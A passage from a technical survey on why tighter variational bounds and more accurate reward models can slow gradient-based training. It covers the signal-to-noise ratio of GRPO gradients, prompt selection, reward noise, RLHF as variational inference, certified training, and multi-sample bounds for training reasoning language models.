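Unlike compression, rarity does lower the SNR. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over correct outputs and its average over incorrect ones. The expected gradient is $p(1-p)\Delta$. Even if all correct outputs had the same $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and all incorrect ones too, the variance from one sample would be $p(1-p)\big(1-4p(1-p)\big)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. For the gradient as a whole, with $G$ outputs per prompt, this gives

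$$\mathrm{SNR}\le\sqrt{\frac{G\,p(1-p)}{1-4p(1-p)}}\,.$$

When the pass rate $p$ is small, the signal shrinks in proportion to $p$, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt p$. With eight outputs and $p = 0.01$, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 0.29.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this result in *SPEED-RL* for pass rates below 1/4 or above 3/4. They define the SNR as the square of the ratio used here, and their limit is $4Gp(1-p)$. In September 2025 they added a note to the preprint saying that it contained an issue under investigation and that its results might change. The limit still follows from the formula above, because the denominator is greater than 1/4 in that range and an estimated baseline only adds noise. At $p=0.5$ the denominator is zero, so the formula sets no limit, and the actual SNR depends on how much the outputs vary. The result therefore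 does not show that prompts of medium difficulty have a high SNR.

Zhang and colleagues also relate the SNR to progress. If the objective's curvature is at most 1 and the step size is 1, the expected improvement from one step is at least

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}^2}\right).$$

This bound no longer guarantees any improvement when the SNR falls below 1. With the best step size, the bracket becomes $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. At an SNR of 0.29, both the guaranteed improvement and the best step size are about 8% of their values with the exact gradient.

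Small groups often provide no signal when correct answers are rare. With $G=8$ and a pass rate of 0.01, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer, so all their rewards are equal. At a pass rate of 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups are all correct or all wrong. Among the groups at 0.01 that do contain a correct answer, 97% contain exactly one. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) attributes noisy GRPO updates to the scarcity of correct answers, because the estimate of what successful outputs have in common is then based on very few examples.

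GRPO's division does not fix this. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) derives an approximate formula for GRPO's SNR in terms of the pass rate. For groups of eight, with other factors equal, the formula gives an SNR about five times higher at a pass rate of 0.5 than at 0.01.

Such prompts are common. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems from a popular training set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 50 attempts on about 34% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model failed all 50 on 25.8%.

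### Measurements

Few researchers have measured the SNR of policy gradients in language models directly. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) did so for a looped language model, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. The team took gradients with respect to the model's final logits, not its parameters, and for each prompt compared the squared length of the average gradient with the scatter across sampled outputs. GRPO's SNR on four mathematics benchmarks was between −12.0 and −16.8 on a logarithmic scale where zero means equal signal and noise, so the noise was far larger than the signal. The team's alternative, which also rewards the intermediate loops, had a higher SNR than GRPO on two of the benchmarks and a lower one on the other two.

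For agents that act over many turns, some of the noise comes from turns that make no difference. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a turn routine if the choice of action does not affect the distribution of the final reward. GRPO applies one weight to every turn in an attempt, so routine turns add noise but no expected signal. A method with a perfect estimate of each turn's value would give them zero weight. If a fraction $\rho$ of turns matter, the ratio of that ideal method's SNR to GRPO's grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, so it doubles when the important turns become four times rarer. In a small artificial environment, this scaling explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured ratio over a fiftyfold range of $\rho$. Pernot and Retault did not test it on a language model.

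The SNR also changes during training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, computed it exactly for simple control problems with Gaussian policies and found that it usually fell as the policy approached the optimum. In a one-step problem where the policy's randomness is small compared with the spread of starting states, halving the standard deviation of the policy's actions roughly halves the SNR. Training pushes this standard deviation towards zero, so the noise can eventually overwhelm the gradient and make training unstable. They calculated the SNR exactly because accurate estimates from samples often need too many attempts to be practical, and estimates from few samples can mislead. The same problem affects measurements on language models, where each attempt takes a lot of compute.

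### Selecting prompts

The most direct remedy is to concentrate sampling on prompts that give a usable signal. SPEED, the method of Zhang and colleagues, first samples four to eight answers per prompt and drops the prompt for that step if all are correct or all are wrong. It samples the remaining answers only for the other prompts. Training on mathematics reached the same accuracy two to six times faster than with the standard methods, though Zhang and colleagues' warning about the preprint applies to this result. Much of the gain can be explained without a theory of noise, because groups with equal rewards have no effect on the policy gradient and SPEED avoids sampling the rest of their answers. The filter also means that the hardest problems rarely enter training until the policy has improved on others.

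*MMR1* selects prompts for models that reason about images and text. It scores each prompt by a weighted sum of $p(1-p)$ and a measure of how much the sampled reasoning varies, and updates the scores periodically. It draws part of each batch in proportion to these scores and the rest uniformly, so that no prompt disappears from training. *MMR1* reports faster convergence, more stable training and better benchmark results, with both parts of the score contributing.

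Its theory, however, does not show that high-variance prompts have a higher SNR. The variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to the reward variance by one of its lemmas, and the squared gradient is assumed to be at least a constant multiple of the reward variance, so the reward variance cancels from the lower bound on the SNR. The limit for rare successes, in which the SNR falls to zero as $p$ does, better justifies selecting prompts by $p(1-p)$.

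### Adding noise to the rewards

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took what looks like the opposite approach and added random noise to discrete rewards. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the rewards were mostly 0 or 1 for each criterion. After 9,000 steps, test accuracy was higher with Gaussian noise than with ordinary GRPO: 90.76% against 89.07% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 52.55% against 48.01% on the harder MATH problems, and 44.67% against 43.10% on geometry problems with diagrams. About 1,000 steps with noise matched 9,000 steps of ordinary GRPO.

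The flatness theorem of Razin and colleagues does not support Wei and colleagues' explanation for the speed-up, which is that the noise increases reward variance and so lowers the minimum training time. The theorem concerns differences between the rewards of different outputs under exact gradients, and Wei and colleagues themselves prove that independent noise leaves the exact gradient unchanged. They also prove that the noise adds to the variance of the gradient estimate, so for an ordinary policy gradient it can only lower the SNR.

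When all the rewards in a group are equal, ordinary GRPO makes no policy-gradient update. With added noise, GRPO's division turns tiny random differences between the rewards into a full-sized random update. Wei and colleagues suggest that such updates help the policy explore and escape flat regions. This amplification cannot fully explain the benefit, because the noise also raised Dr. GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 86.13% to 87.69%, and Dr. GRPO does not divide. Noise about ten times larger made results worse. Adding noise had no discernible effect with a reward model that gives continuous scores, so the method offers little for the compressed reward models that Razin and colleagues studied.

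### Training scores to spread out

The last option is to change the reward model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* trains a model of safety costs from human comparisons and adds what it calls an SNR loss,

$$-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)}{H},$$

where $\hat C$ is the predicted cost of an attempt, $H$ is the entropy of the preference labels and $\zeta$ sets the strength. This is not the SNR of a gradient. Since the labels do not depend on the cost model, the loss simply rewards it for spreading out its predictions.

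The team tested several strengths on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while keeping its true cost below 20. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| $\zeta$ | Cost midway through training | Final return | Final cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.8 ± 2.8 | 20.7 ± 1.4 | 18.4 ± 2.6 |
| 0.00001 | 24.5 ± 2.5 | 20.6 ± 1.6 | 19.2 ± 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 18.4 ± 2.3 | 23.4 ± 1.1 | 18.5 ± 2.0 |
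| 0.01 | 17.9 ± 8.1 | 6.5 ± 1.8 | 21.9 ± 5.9 |

A moderate weight on the variance loss brought the cost under the limit sooner and improved the final return. With a weight ten times larger, the robot rarely reached its goals and its average cost ended above the limit. This loss falls as the predictions spread out, whether or not the human comparisons support the spread, so a large weight can make the cost model exaggerate meaningless differences.

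## Whether the two results have a common cause

Tight bounds and accurate reward models can both leave a learner with a poor gradient, so it is natural to ask whether the same thing goes wrong in both cases. No author seems to have made this comparison in print. The nearest is *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), which describes an "objective mismatch" between the reward model, the policy's training and its evaluation, but only within RLHF. Razin and colleagues compare their result with distillation, in which one language model learns from another's outputs, and do not discuss variational bounds. The case for a common cause is therefore a new synthesis, not a published position. It rests on four premises:

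- People grade a stand-in objective by its values. They grade a bound by its gap to the log-probability, and a reward model by the share of pairs it ranks correctly.
- The learner moves by derivatives.
- A good grade puts no floor under the derivative.
- The derivative fails in the same way in both cases.

All of these hold except the last, which holds only in part.

### Good grades and small gradients

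A more accurate reward model or a tighter bound can do worse only when training has to follow a gradient. Best-of-N sampling uses no gradient and only compares rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Likewise, a larger $K$ never lowers the bound for any setting of the two networks, so an optimiser that could jump straight to the bound's highest point would guarantee at least as high a log-probability with a larger $K$.

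An accurate reward model or a tight bound can still give a small gradient. If a reward model has 100% accuracy, shrinking all its reward differences towards zero leaves the accuracy unchanged but shrinks the gradient. The problem is worse for bounds, because tightness itself limits how steep the bound can be over a wide region. If the bound is within $\delta$ of the log-probability for every inference network under consideration, changing $\phi$ can raise it by at most $\delta$, since the log-probability does not depend on $\phi$. In the example of two shifted Gaussians with $\phi=0.5$, training can raise the bound by at most 0.125 at $K=1$ and about 0.0014 at $K=100$.

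So a tight bound must be nearly flat in $\phi$, while an accurate reward model can be flat but need not be. Razin and colleagues make a similar distinction between their result and distillation. In one distillation setting they discuss, strong teachers inherently give weak supervision, whereas high accuracy does not make a reward model a poor teacher. In this respect, a tight bound is more like the strong distillation teacher than like the accurate reward model.

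There is another asymmetry. Accuracy ignores the size of the rewards, and a grade that measured it would protect the gradient. The policy gradient is the average of $r(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which never differentiates the reward. If every reward is within $\delta$ of the ground truth, the gradient is therefore within $\delta$ times the average length of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ of the ground truth's gradient. Reward model A in the three-output example would fail such a test. It ranks every pair correctly, but even after the best constant shift, some of its rewards are wrong by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A closer match in value does not rescue the inference network in this way, because training differentiates the bound itself, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. (Even for rewards, the protection is only as good as the ground truth, whose own gradient may be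 small.)

### RLHF as variational inference

The two settings are also formally connected because the KL-penalised objective of RLHF is an ELBO multiplied by $\lambda$. The idea comes from control theory and predates RLHF for language models. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews several versions of it and explains it with an artificial binary variable that records whether an action was "optimal". Actions with higher rewards are more likely to count as optimal, so an agent can choose actions by inferring which ones were probably taken, given that they were optimal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applied this idea to language models.

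Take a single prompt, and let an output $y$ be optimal with probability $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. (This requires rewards of zero or less, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant.) The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ serves as the prior. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of outputs given that they are optimal is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

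If the policy $\pi$ proposes the outputs, the importance weight of an output is $w(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}/\pi(y)$. Taking its logarithm, averaging over $\pi$ and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives the RLHF objective. Replacing the numerator of $w$ by $Z\pi^*(y)$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

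The term $\lambda\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats this proof for agents that act over many steps.

In this picture, the policy is the inference network, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior it is trained to match. The reward model and the reference policy together define that posterior, as the generative network does in variational inference. The reward model is not itself a bound. RLHF therefore resembles the Bayesian applications in which the generative model is fixed and only the inference network is trained.

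Reward-model accuracy and bound tightness measure different parts of the problem. Changing the reward model changes the target distribution, $\pi^*$. Changing $K$ doesn't change the posterior, only how the objective penalises a mismatch with it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. For the inference network, a larger $K$ can only cause a failure to approximate, whereas a reward model with low variance can cause either problem, depending on $\lambda$.

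The three-output example shows both. The initial probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. With $\lambda=0.05$, training on the true rewards can raise the objective by 0.58, and the best policy almost always produces the third output. With the rewards compressed fiftyfold, it can raise the objective by only 0.00045. The policy that achieves this has an average true reward of about 0.35, compared with 0.30 at the start, so even perfect optimisation would accomplish little. In general, when the spread of the rewards is small compared with $\lambda$, the available gain is approximately

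$$\lambda\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{2\lambda}.$$

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts this in Bayesian terms: with a strong penalty, the reward is weak evidence and the update is modest.

If $\lambda$ is reduced to 0.001, a value that developers have used, the best policy for the compressed rewards again produces the third output 99.98% of the time, so the optimum is far from the starting point. The gradient at the start is as small as before, because the penalty contributes nothing to it there. Only this second case has a flat landscape in the sense of a tiny gradient and a distant optimum.

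The formal link requires a penalty, and many developers now train without one when a program can check the answers. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy then puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, so there is no posterior to approximate. The link also identifies the optimum but does not describe how training approaches it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance, so where training stops may matter more than where the optimum lies.

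As Levine explains, when the environment is random, conditioning on success also favours risky actions that happened to turn out well. This problem doesn't arise when a model writes an answer, because each token just extends the text, but it may arise when an agent uses unreliable tools.

### Two kinds of low variance

In variational inference, low variance is usually good news. If the proposal matches the posterior, every importance weight equals $Z$, so the log-weights have zero variance. In RLHF, low reward variance is a warning that training may stall. The formal link seems to turn these into contradictory claims about the same quantity, but the two variances differ by the penalty:

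$$\lambda\log w(y)=r(y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

At the optimum, the penalty exactly cancels the differences in reward, but the rewards themselves can still vary a lot, even more than they did at the start of training. With the true rewards from the example and $\lambda=0.5$, the best policy produces the three outputs with probabilities of about 21%, 47% and 32%. Between the start of training and this optimum, the variance of the log-weights falls from 0.44 to zero, while the reward variance rises from 0.11 to 0.13.

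At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the penalty is zero for every output and the variance of the log-weights is the reward variance divided by $\lambda^2$. Low reward variance then means that the policy is close to the target defined by this reward model, but only if the variance is low compared with $\lambda^2$. If the reward model has compressed the true rewards, that target is a poor one. When the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is very small or zero, low reward variance does not indicate that the policy is close to the optimum.

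A variance that is merely close to zero can mislead in variational inference too. Suppose that $\lambda=0.05$, the rewards are the true ones, and the policy now produces the second output 99.99% of the time and the third 0.01% of the time. The variance of its log-weights is about 0.03, down from 44 at the start of training. Yet the policy's divergence from $\pi^*$ is 8.6, because $\pi^*$ almost always produces the third output. The variance is an average over the outputs that the policy samples, so a good output that the policy hardly ever produces has little effect on it. For the same reason, a proposal that covers only one peak of a two-peaked posterior looks better than it is.

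This also explains why *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) does not conflict with Razin and colleagues. It recommends keeping $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ close to 1 to limit a variance and so tighten a bound, but that variance depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Razin and colleagues want more variance in the rewards of the outputs the policy already produces, so a training run could follow both recommendations.

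### The failures side by side

The table compares a larger $K$, as it affects the inference network, with an accurate reward model whose rewards are close together.

| | Tighter bound | Accurate, compressed rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target of training | Same posterior | Closer to the initial policy, if there is a KL penalty |
| Expected gradient | Shrinks as $1/K$ | Shrinks in proportion to the reward differences |
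| Sampling noise | Shrinks only as $1/\sqrt K$ with the ordinary estimator | Shrinks as fast as the gradient, unless some noise has another source |
| SNR | Falls as $1/\sqrt K$ with the ordinary estimator | Unchanged by compression alone |
| Direction of the expected gradient | Changes, arguably for the better | Unchanged at the start if all differences shrink equally |
| Does the harm grow with the grade? | Yes, once $K$ is large enough for the mismatch | No, since accuracy does not determine reward variance |
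| Does a larger step size help? | Not with the ordinary estimator | Yes, if nothing else competes with the gradient |
| Does a better estimator help? | Yes, it can make the SNR grow with $K$ | Only against sampling noise |
| Dependence on the learner | How well the proposal matches the posterior | Which outputs the policy produces |

Part of the contrast comes from how each team measured harm. Rainforth and colleagues used the SNR, which ignores the size of the gradient, so a reward model that compresses every difference equally would count as harmless. Razin and colleagues used training time with exact gradients and a vanishing step size, which ignores noise. Every tight bound is harmful by that measure, even if its estimator is excellent. For the shifted Gaussians near the optimum, for example, the inference network learns about $K$ times as slowly from the importance-weighted bound as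 from the ELBO.

Ordinary RLHF also has no counterpart to $K$. Its policy gradient is the score-function gradient of an ELBO, which is the case $K=1$, so the theorem about large $K$ does not apply, even though the objective belongs to the same family.

### Reward variance, flatness and noise as the shared cause

Lower reward variance at first seems a plausible common cause. In the score-function form of the importance-weighted gradient, $\log\hat Z$ acts as a reward that all $K$ samples share. Its variance falls as $K$ grows, from 0.25 at $K=1$ to about 0.003 at $K=100$ for the shifted Gaussians.

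Low reward variance explains slow learning in RLHF, but not the fading gradient of the inference network. All $K$ samples contribute to the gradient of the same parameter, and together they make up for the lower variance. The part of the expected gradient that comes from the shared reward is −0.5 at $K=1$ and approaches −0.5 again for large $K$. The weights also depend on $\phi$, which adds a second part that is zero at $K=1$ and approaches +0.5. For large $K$ the two parts nearly cancel, leaving about $-0.64/K$.

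Flatness is a better candidate for a common cause. In both cases the expected gradient can be tiny while the best parameters are far away. But the cases differ in how much improvement is still possible. When a tight bound is flat in $\phi$, a better $\phi$ would raise the bound only slightly. Burda and colleagues wanted this tolerance for a crude inference network. The flatness matters mainly to someone who needs the inference network for its own sake, or whose $K$ is too small to make up for a bad one. When compressed rewards make the RLHF objective flat, nearly all of the possible improvement in ground truth reward may still remain.

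A larger step size can make up for a small gradient, so the serious damage occurs when something else does not shrink with the gradient. With the tighter bound, that is the noise of the ordinary gradient estimator. With the reward model, it can be the KL penalty, a judge's random errors, or the gradients from other prompts in the batch.

*RAGEN-2* measured such an imbalance in language-model agents. It sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and compared the size of the task-reward gradient with that of the gradient from the regularisation terms (a KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs). The task gradient grew steadily with reward variance, while the regularisation gradient stayed about the same. On low-variance prompts, the updates therefore came mostly from terms that do not depend on whether the agent succeeded. *RAGEN-2* attributes "template collapse" to this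 imbalance, meaning that an agent's reasoning looks varied but barely depends on the input. Training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. This supports the diagnosis, but dropping low-variance prompts also removes their sampling noise, which could explain some of the improvement.

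*RAGEN-2* describes the imbalance as a low signal-to-noise ratio, which makes the two results sound more alike than they are. Its ratio for a prompt is

$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{signal}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{task noise}}\rVert+\lVert g_{\text{reg}}\rVert},$$

so it counts the regularisation gradient $g_{\text{reg}}$ as noise. Rainforth and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the estimate, which more samples can reduce. More samples do nothing to reduce the average pull of a KL penalty.

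In this narrower sense, a low SNR is not a common cause either. The classifier experiment by Razin and colleagues stalled even with exact gradients, which have no noise. One could broaden the term to cover any gradient that is small relative to whatever competes with it. That definition fits the harmful cases on both sides, but it does not indicate a remedy. A better gradient estimator removes most of the inference network's problem without changing the bound. If the KL penalty overwhelms the rewards, only a weaker penalty or more widely spaced rewards will help.

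Razin and colleagues do discuss noise at one point, warning that multiplying all rewards by a constant may amplify sampling noise along with the gradient. In their preliminary experiments, such scaling did not change the trends. They suggest that it might work better with more outputs per prompt, which is close to the reasoning behind the SNR theorem. But they did not measure the noise, so these experiments do not show that noise was the reason scaling had no effect on the trends.

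They also mention a remedy for the flatness itself, the natural policy gradient, which corrects for the way the parameters control the probabilities. For a tabular policy, it changes each logit at the rate $r(y)-V$ instead of $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$, so a good output's logit no longer rises slowly just because the output is rare. For a language model, it would require inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which is impractical. Even for a tabular policy, it would not undo the compression of rewards, since rewards 50 times closer together still change the logits 50 times more slowly.

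In both results, therefore, the expected gradient is small, and the usual measure of quality (tightness for bounds, accuracy for reward models) does not show this. The results differ in why the gradient is small and in what makes a small gradient a problem.

### A third mechanism in certified training

In certified training, too, using a tighter bound can produce a worse model, but for a reason other than small or noisy gradients. The resemblance between the two results is therefore weaker evidence for a common cause than it would be if tighter bounds and more accurate reward models led to worse training only under those conditions.

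Certified training aims to produce an image classifier whose answer provably stays the same when someone changes every pixel by up to a small amount. Computing the worst such change exactly is intractable, so methods use convex relaxations, which replace the network's non-linear steps with simpler shapes that enclose them. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and training minimises that bound. The loosest common relaxation, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Tighter relaxations also track how neurons depend on one another.

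Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small network on MNIST with five relaxations. They measured certified robustness, the share of test images for which the relaxation could prove that the answer was correct and would stay correct. IBP reached 86.8%, while CROWN, the tightest of the five on an ordinary network, reached 70.2%. No tighter relaxation beat IBP consistently across four datasets.

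They also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation never gives a worse result than a looser one. For any given network, the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one certifies, so its best achievable result is at least as good. When a tighter relaxation does give worse results, the cause must therefore be the optimisation, as with variational bounds.

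But the gradient here need not be small or noisy. One cause is that tight relaxations can make the loss jump. CROWN chooses between two lower bounds for each neuron, depending on the range of the neuron's input, and a tiny change in the weights can flip the choice. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one weight $w$. For $w$ between 0 and 1, CROWN's lower bound on the network's output is $w$. For $w$ between −1 and 0, it is 1. An optimiser minimising this bound from $w=0.5$ follows an exact gradient of 1 down towards $w=0$, with no indication of the jump ahead, and then steps past 0 onto a plateau where the bound is at its highest value in the range.

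The other cause Jovanović and colleagues identify is sensitivity, meaning that the bounds can be complicated functions of the weights, with many local optima. As the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while CROWN's are ratios of polynomials. The degree of these polynomials could be as high as 60,000 for a network with three weight layers of 100 neurons each.

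An experiment with deliberately loosened versions of IBP separates the effect of jumps from the effect of tightness. In the continuous version, the team widened every interval by a fixed amount before each non-linear step. In the other versions, the widening varied between zero and that amount, jumping back whenever it reached one end. These versions are strictly tighter than the continuous one, and a parameter $F$ controls how often they jump. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of certified robustness on MNIST over four runs, for one amount of widening.

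| Version | Certified robustness |
| --- | --- |
| Continuous, loosest | 73.4% ± 2.0 |
| $F=1$ | 78.3% ± 0.8 |
| $F=10$ | 75.6% ± 1.3 |
| $F=100$ | 68.0% ± 2.5 |
| $F=300$ | 24.9% ± 13.8 |
| $F=1000$ | 11.3% ± 0.0 |

The tighter relaxation trained a better network when there were few jumps, as one would naively expect, but training failed completely when there were many. Neither the importance-weighted bound nor the expected reward has such jumps, so they cannot explain the results for inference networks or policies. But the failure shows that a better approximation can coincide with worse training for unrelated reasons, so the resemblance between those results is weaker evidence for a shared cause.

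The remedy again leaves the relaxation alone and changes the optimisation. Balauca and colleagues replaced the loss at each setting of the weights by its average over small Gaussian changes to them, which removes the jumps. They estimated this average in two ways: PGPE, which uses only values of the loss, and RGS, which also uses its gradients. The table gives the certified accuracy of the trained networks. (DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN.)

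| Relaxation | Tightness score | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.55 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.68 | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 2.93 | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, tighter bounds give better results. This reversal is partly due to IBP getting worse, and the best result with DeepPoly is only 0.65 points above the best with IBP. Too little smoothing left a bad local minimum in place, while ten times the amount that removed it made the loss almost flat and erased the minimum that training was supposed to find.

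## Multi-sample bounds used to train language models by reinforcement

Ordinary RLHF has no counterpart to $K$, but some newer methods for training language models to reason put several samples inside a logarithm. They maximise the log-probability of the correct answer and derive the reward from a bound on it.

### Reasoning traces as hidden variables

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it answers. Many traces $z$ can lead to the correct answer $a$, so the probability of answering a question $x$ correctly is a sum over all of them:

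$$p=\sum_z \pi(z|x)\,\pi(a|x,z).$$

This is a latent-variable model in which the answer is the data and the trace is the hidden variable. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, sample the traces from the language model itself. The proposal then equals the prior $\pi(z|x)$, the two cancel in the importance weight, and only $\pi(a|x,z)$ remains. The bound becomes

$$\mathcal L_K=\mathbb E_{z_1,\dots,z_K\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\pi(a|x,z_k)\right]\le\log p .$$

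At $K=1$, the reward for a trace is the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer after writing the trace. This requires a reference answer but no program to check answers, so the method also works on data such as mathematical proofs.

Suppose half of a model's traces lead to the correct answer 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then $p=0.5$ and $\log p$ is −0.69. The bound is −1.20 at $K=1$, −0.95 at $K=2$ and −0.74 at $K=8$.

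### Which half of the theorem applies

$\log p$ depends on the model that generates the traces, whereas $\log Z$ in an auto-encoder does not depend on $\phi$. As $K$ grows, the expected gradient approaches $\nabla\log p$, so the model's parameters behave like the auto-encoder's $\theta$.

The noise still depends on the estimator. Traces are text, so their part of the gradient is a score-function gradient, and all $K$ traces share the reward $\log\frac1K\sum_k\pi(a|x,z_k)$. Without a baseline, the gradient noise grows as $\sqrt K$. Tang and colleagues cite Rainforth and colleagues for this high variance, though Rainforth and colleagues' 2018 theorem concerns a different estimator. Tang and colleagues use VIMCO's arithmetic leave-one-out baseline. For large $K$, this leaves a coefficient of about $\frac1K\big(\pi(a|x,z_k)/p-1\big)$ on each trace's score, and the noise falls as $1/\sqrt K$.

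If a separate network proposes the traces, $\log p$ does not depend on that network's parameters. Those parameters therefore behave like $\phi$, and with the same baseline, the SNR of their gradient estimates falls as $K$ grows.

The table shows exact values for the example at $K=8$. The parameter is a logit that raises the probability of good traces. The separate network also starts by proposing good traces half the time.

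| Source of the traces | Baseline | Expected gradient | Standard deviation | SNR | As $K$ grows, SNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | None | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.33 | falls as $1/\sqrt K$ |
| The model itself | Leave-one-out | 0.44 | 0.13 | 3.3 | grows |
| A separate network | Leave-one-out | 0.063 | 0.21 | 0.31 | falls as $1/\sqrt K$ |

Tang and colleagues show that a KL penalty on the trace's divergence from the reference policy, with weight $\lambda=1$, turns the single-sample bound into an ELBO for a process in which the reference policy writes the trace. The trained model is then only a proposal for those traces. If the ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ went inside the multi-sample logarithm, the part of the gradient that trains trace-writing would fade. This doesn't happen in their method because they keep the penalty outside the logarithm and use $\lambda=0.001$.

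### More samples inside the bound

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on MATH, with four traces per question. One version averaged four single-sample bounds ($M=4$, $K=1$) and another used a single four-sample bound ($M=1$, $K=4$). The tighter bound gave noticeably higher training reward at the same divergence from the initial policy. On test questions, models trained with it did about as well as models trained by reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers. The theorem predicts that a tighter bound would hurt the training of an inference network, so the benefit here is what one would expect if the language model's parameters behave like $\theta$.

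They also tried $K=1$, 2, 4 and 8, and each increase made training more efficient in the same sense. This comparison is less controlled, because a larger $K$ also meant more traces per update. They did not measure gradient noise in either comparison. They also divided the coefficients by their standard deviation and clipped them to the range −1 to 1, so the updates did not keep the size of the bound's gradient.

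The method's main advantage is on answers that are hard to check. In one set of mathematical questions, the checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers. On these questions, a 70-billion-parameter model improved faster with the method than with the checker's reward, when a language model helped judge the results. On proofs, the method gave reference proofs a higher probability than supervised training did. The team did not test whether the model's own proofs were correct.

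### A separate network that knows the answer

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second language model to propose reasoning traces. This model receives the correct answer as a hint, which makes useful traces easier to find. The reasoning model is trained on a $K$-sample importance-weighted bound, whose gradient weights each trace's contribution by its normalised importance weight.

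Zhou and colleagues also derive the bound's gradient for the proposal network, which is the score-function formula that VIMCO was designed to improve. They do not use it to train the proposal, because in pilot experiments a network trained this way tended to take shortcuts such as copying the answer into the trace. Instead, they sample traces from the reasoning model, weight them by how often they lead to correct answers, and train the proposal to imitate them. This method follows reweighted wake-sleep and avoids the tight bound's fading gradient, although they did not choose it to avoid that problem.

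In an experiment with 1,000 training examples, raising $K$ from 1 to 32 showed that more traces could improve the reasoning model. The proposal was already trained, so the experiment tested only how $K$ affects the training of $\theta$. It did not measure the SNR of the proposal's gradient, and none of the papers in this group has tested whether a network that proposes traces gets a noisier signal as $K$ grows.

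The objective they use in practice also differs from the bound. If the reasoning model gives every token 10% more probability than the proposal does, the likelihood ratio for a 1,000-token trace is about $10^{41}$, and a single trace can take nearly all the weight. They therefore take the ratio's 1,000th root, which is 1.1. This reduces variance but introduces bias, and a larger $K$ is no longer guaranteed to tighten the bound.

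The proposal network appears to help. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the method averaged 55.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. When the initial reasoning model proposed the traces without a hint, the average was 48.2.

### Maximum likelihood from correct and incorrect answers

The bound of Tang and colleagues needs the probability of a particular answer. A checker only marks answers as right or wrong, so each weight would be 0 or 1. There is always some chance that all $K$ attempts fail, which would mean taking the logarithm of zero, so the bound would be minus infinity.

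*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates $\log p$ in another way. Here $p$ is the pass rate, and pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ outputs is correct, $1-(1-p)^k$. The logarithm has the expansion

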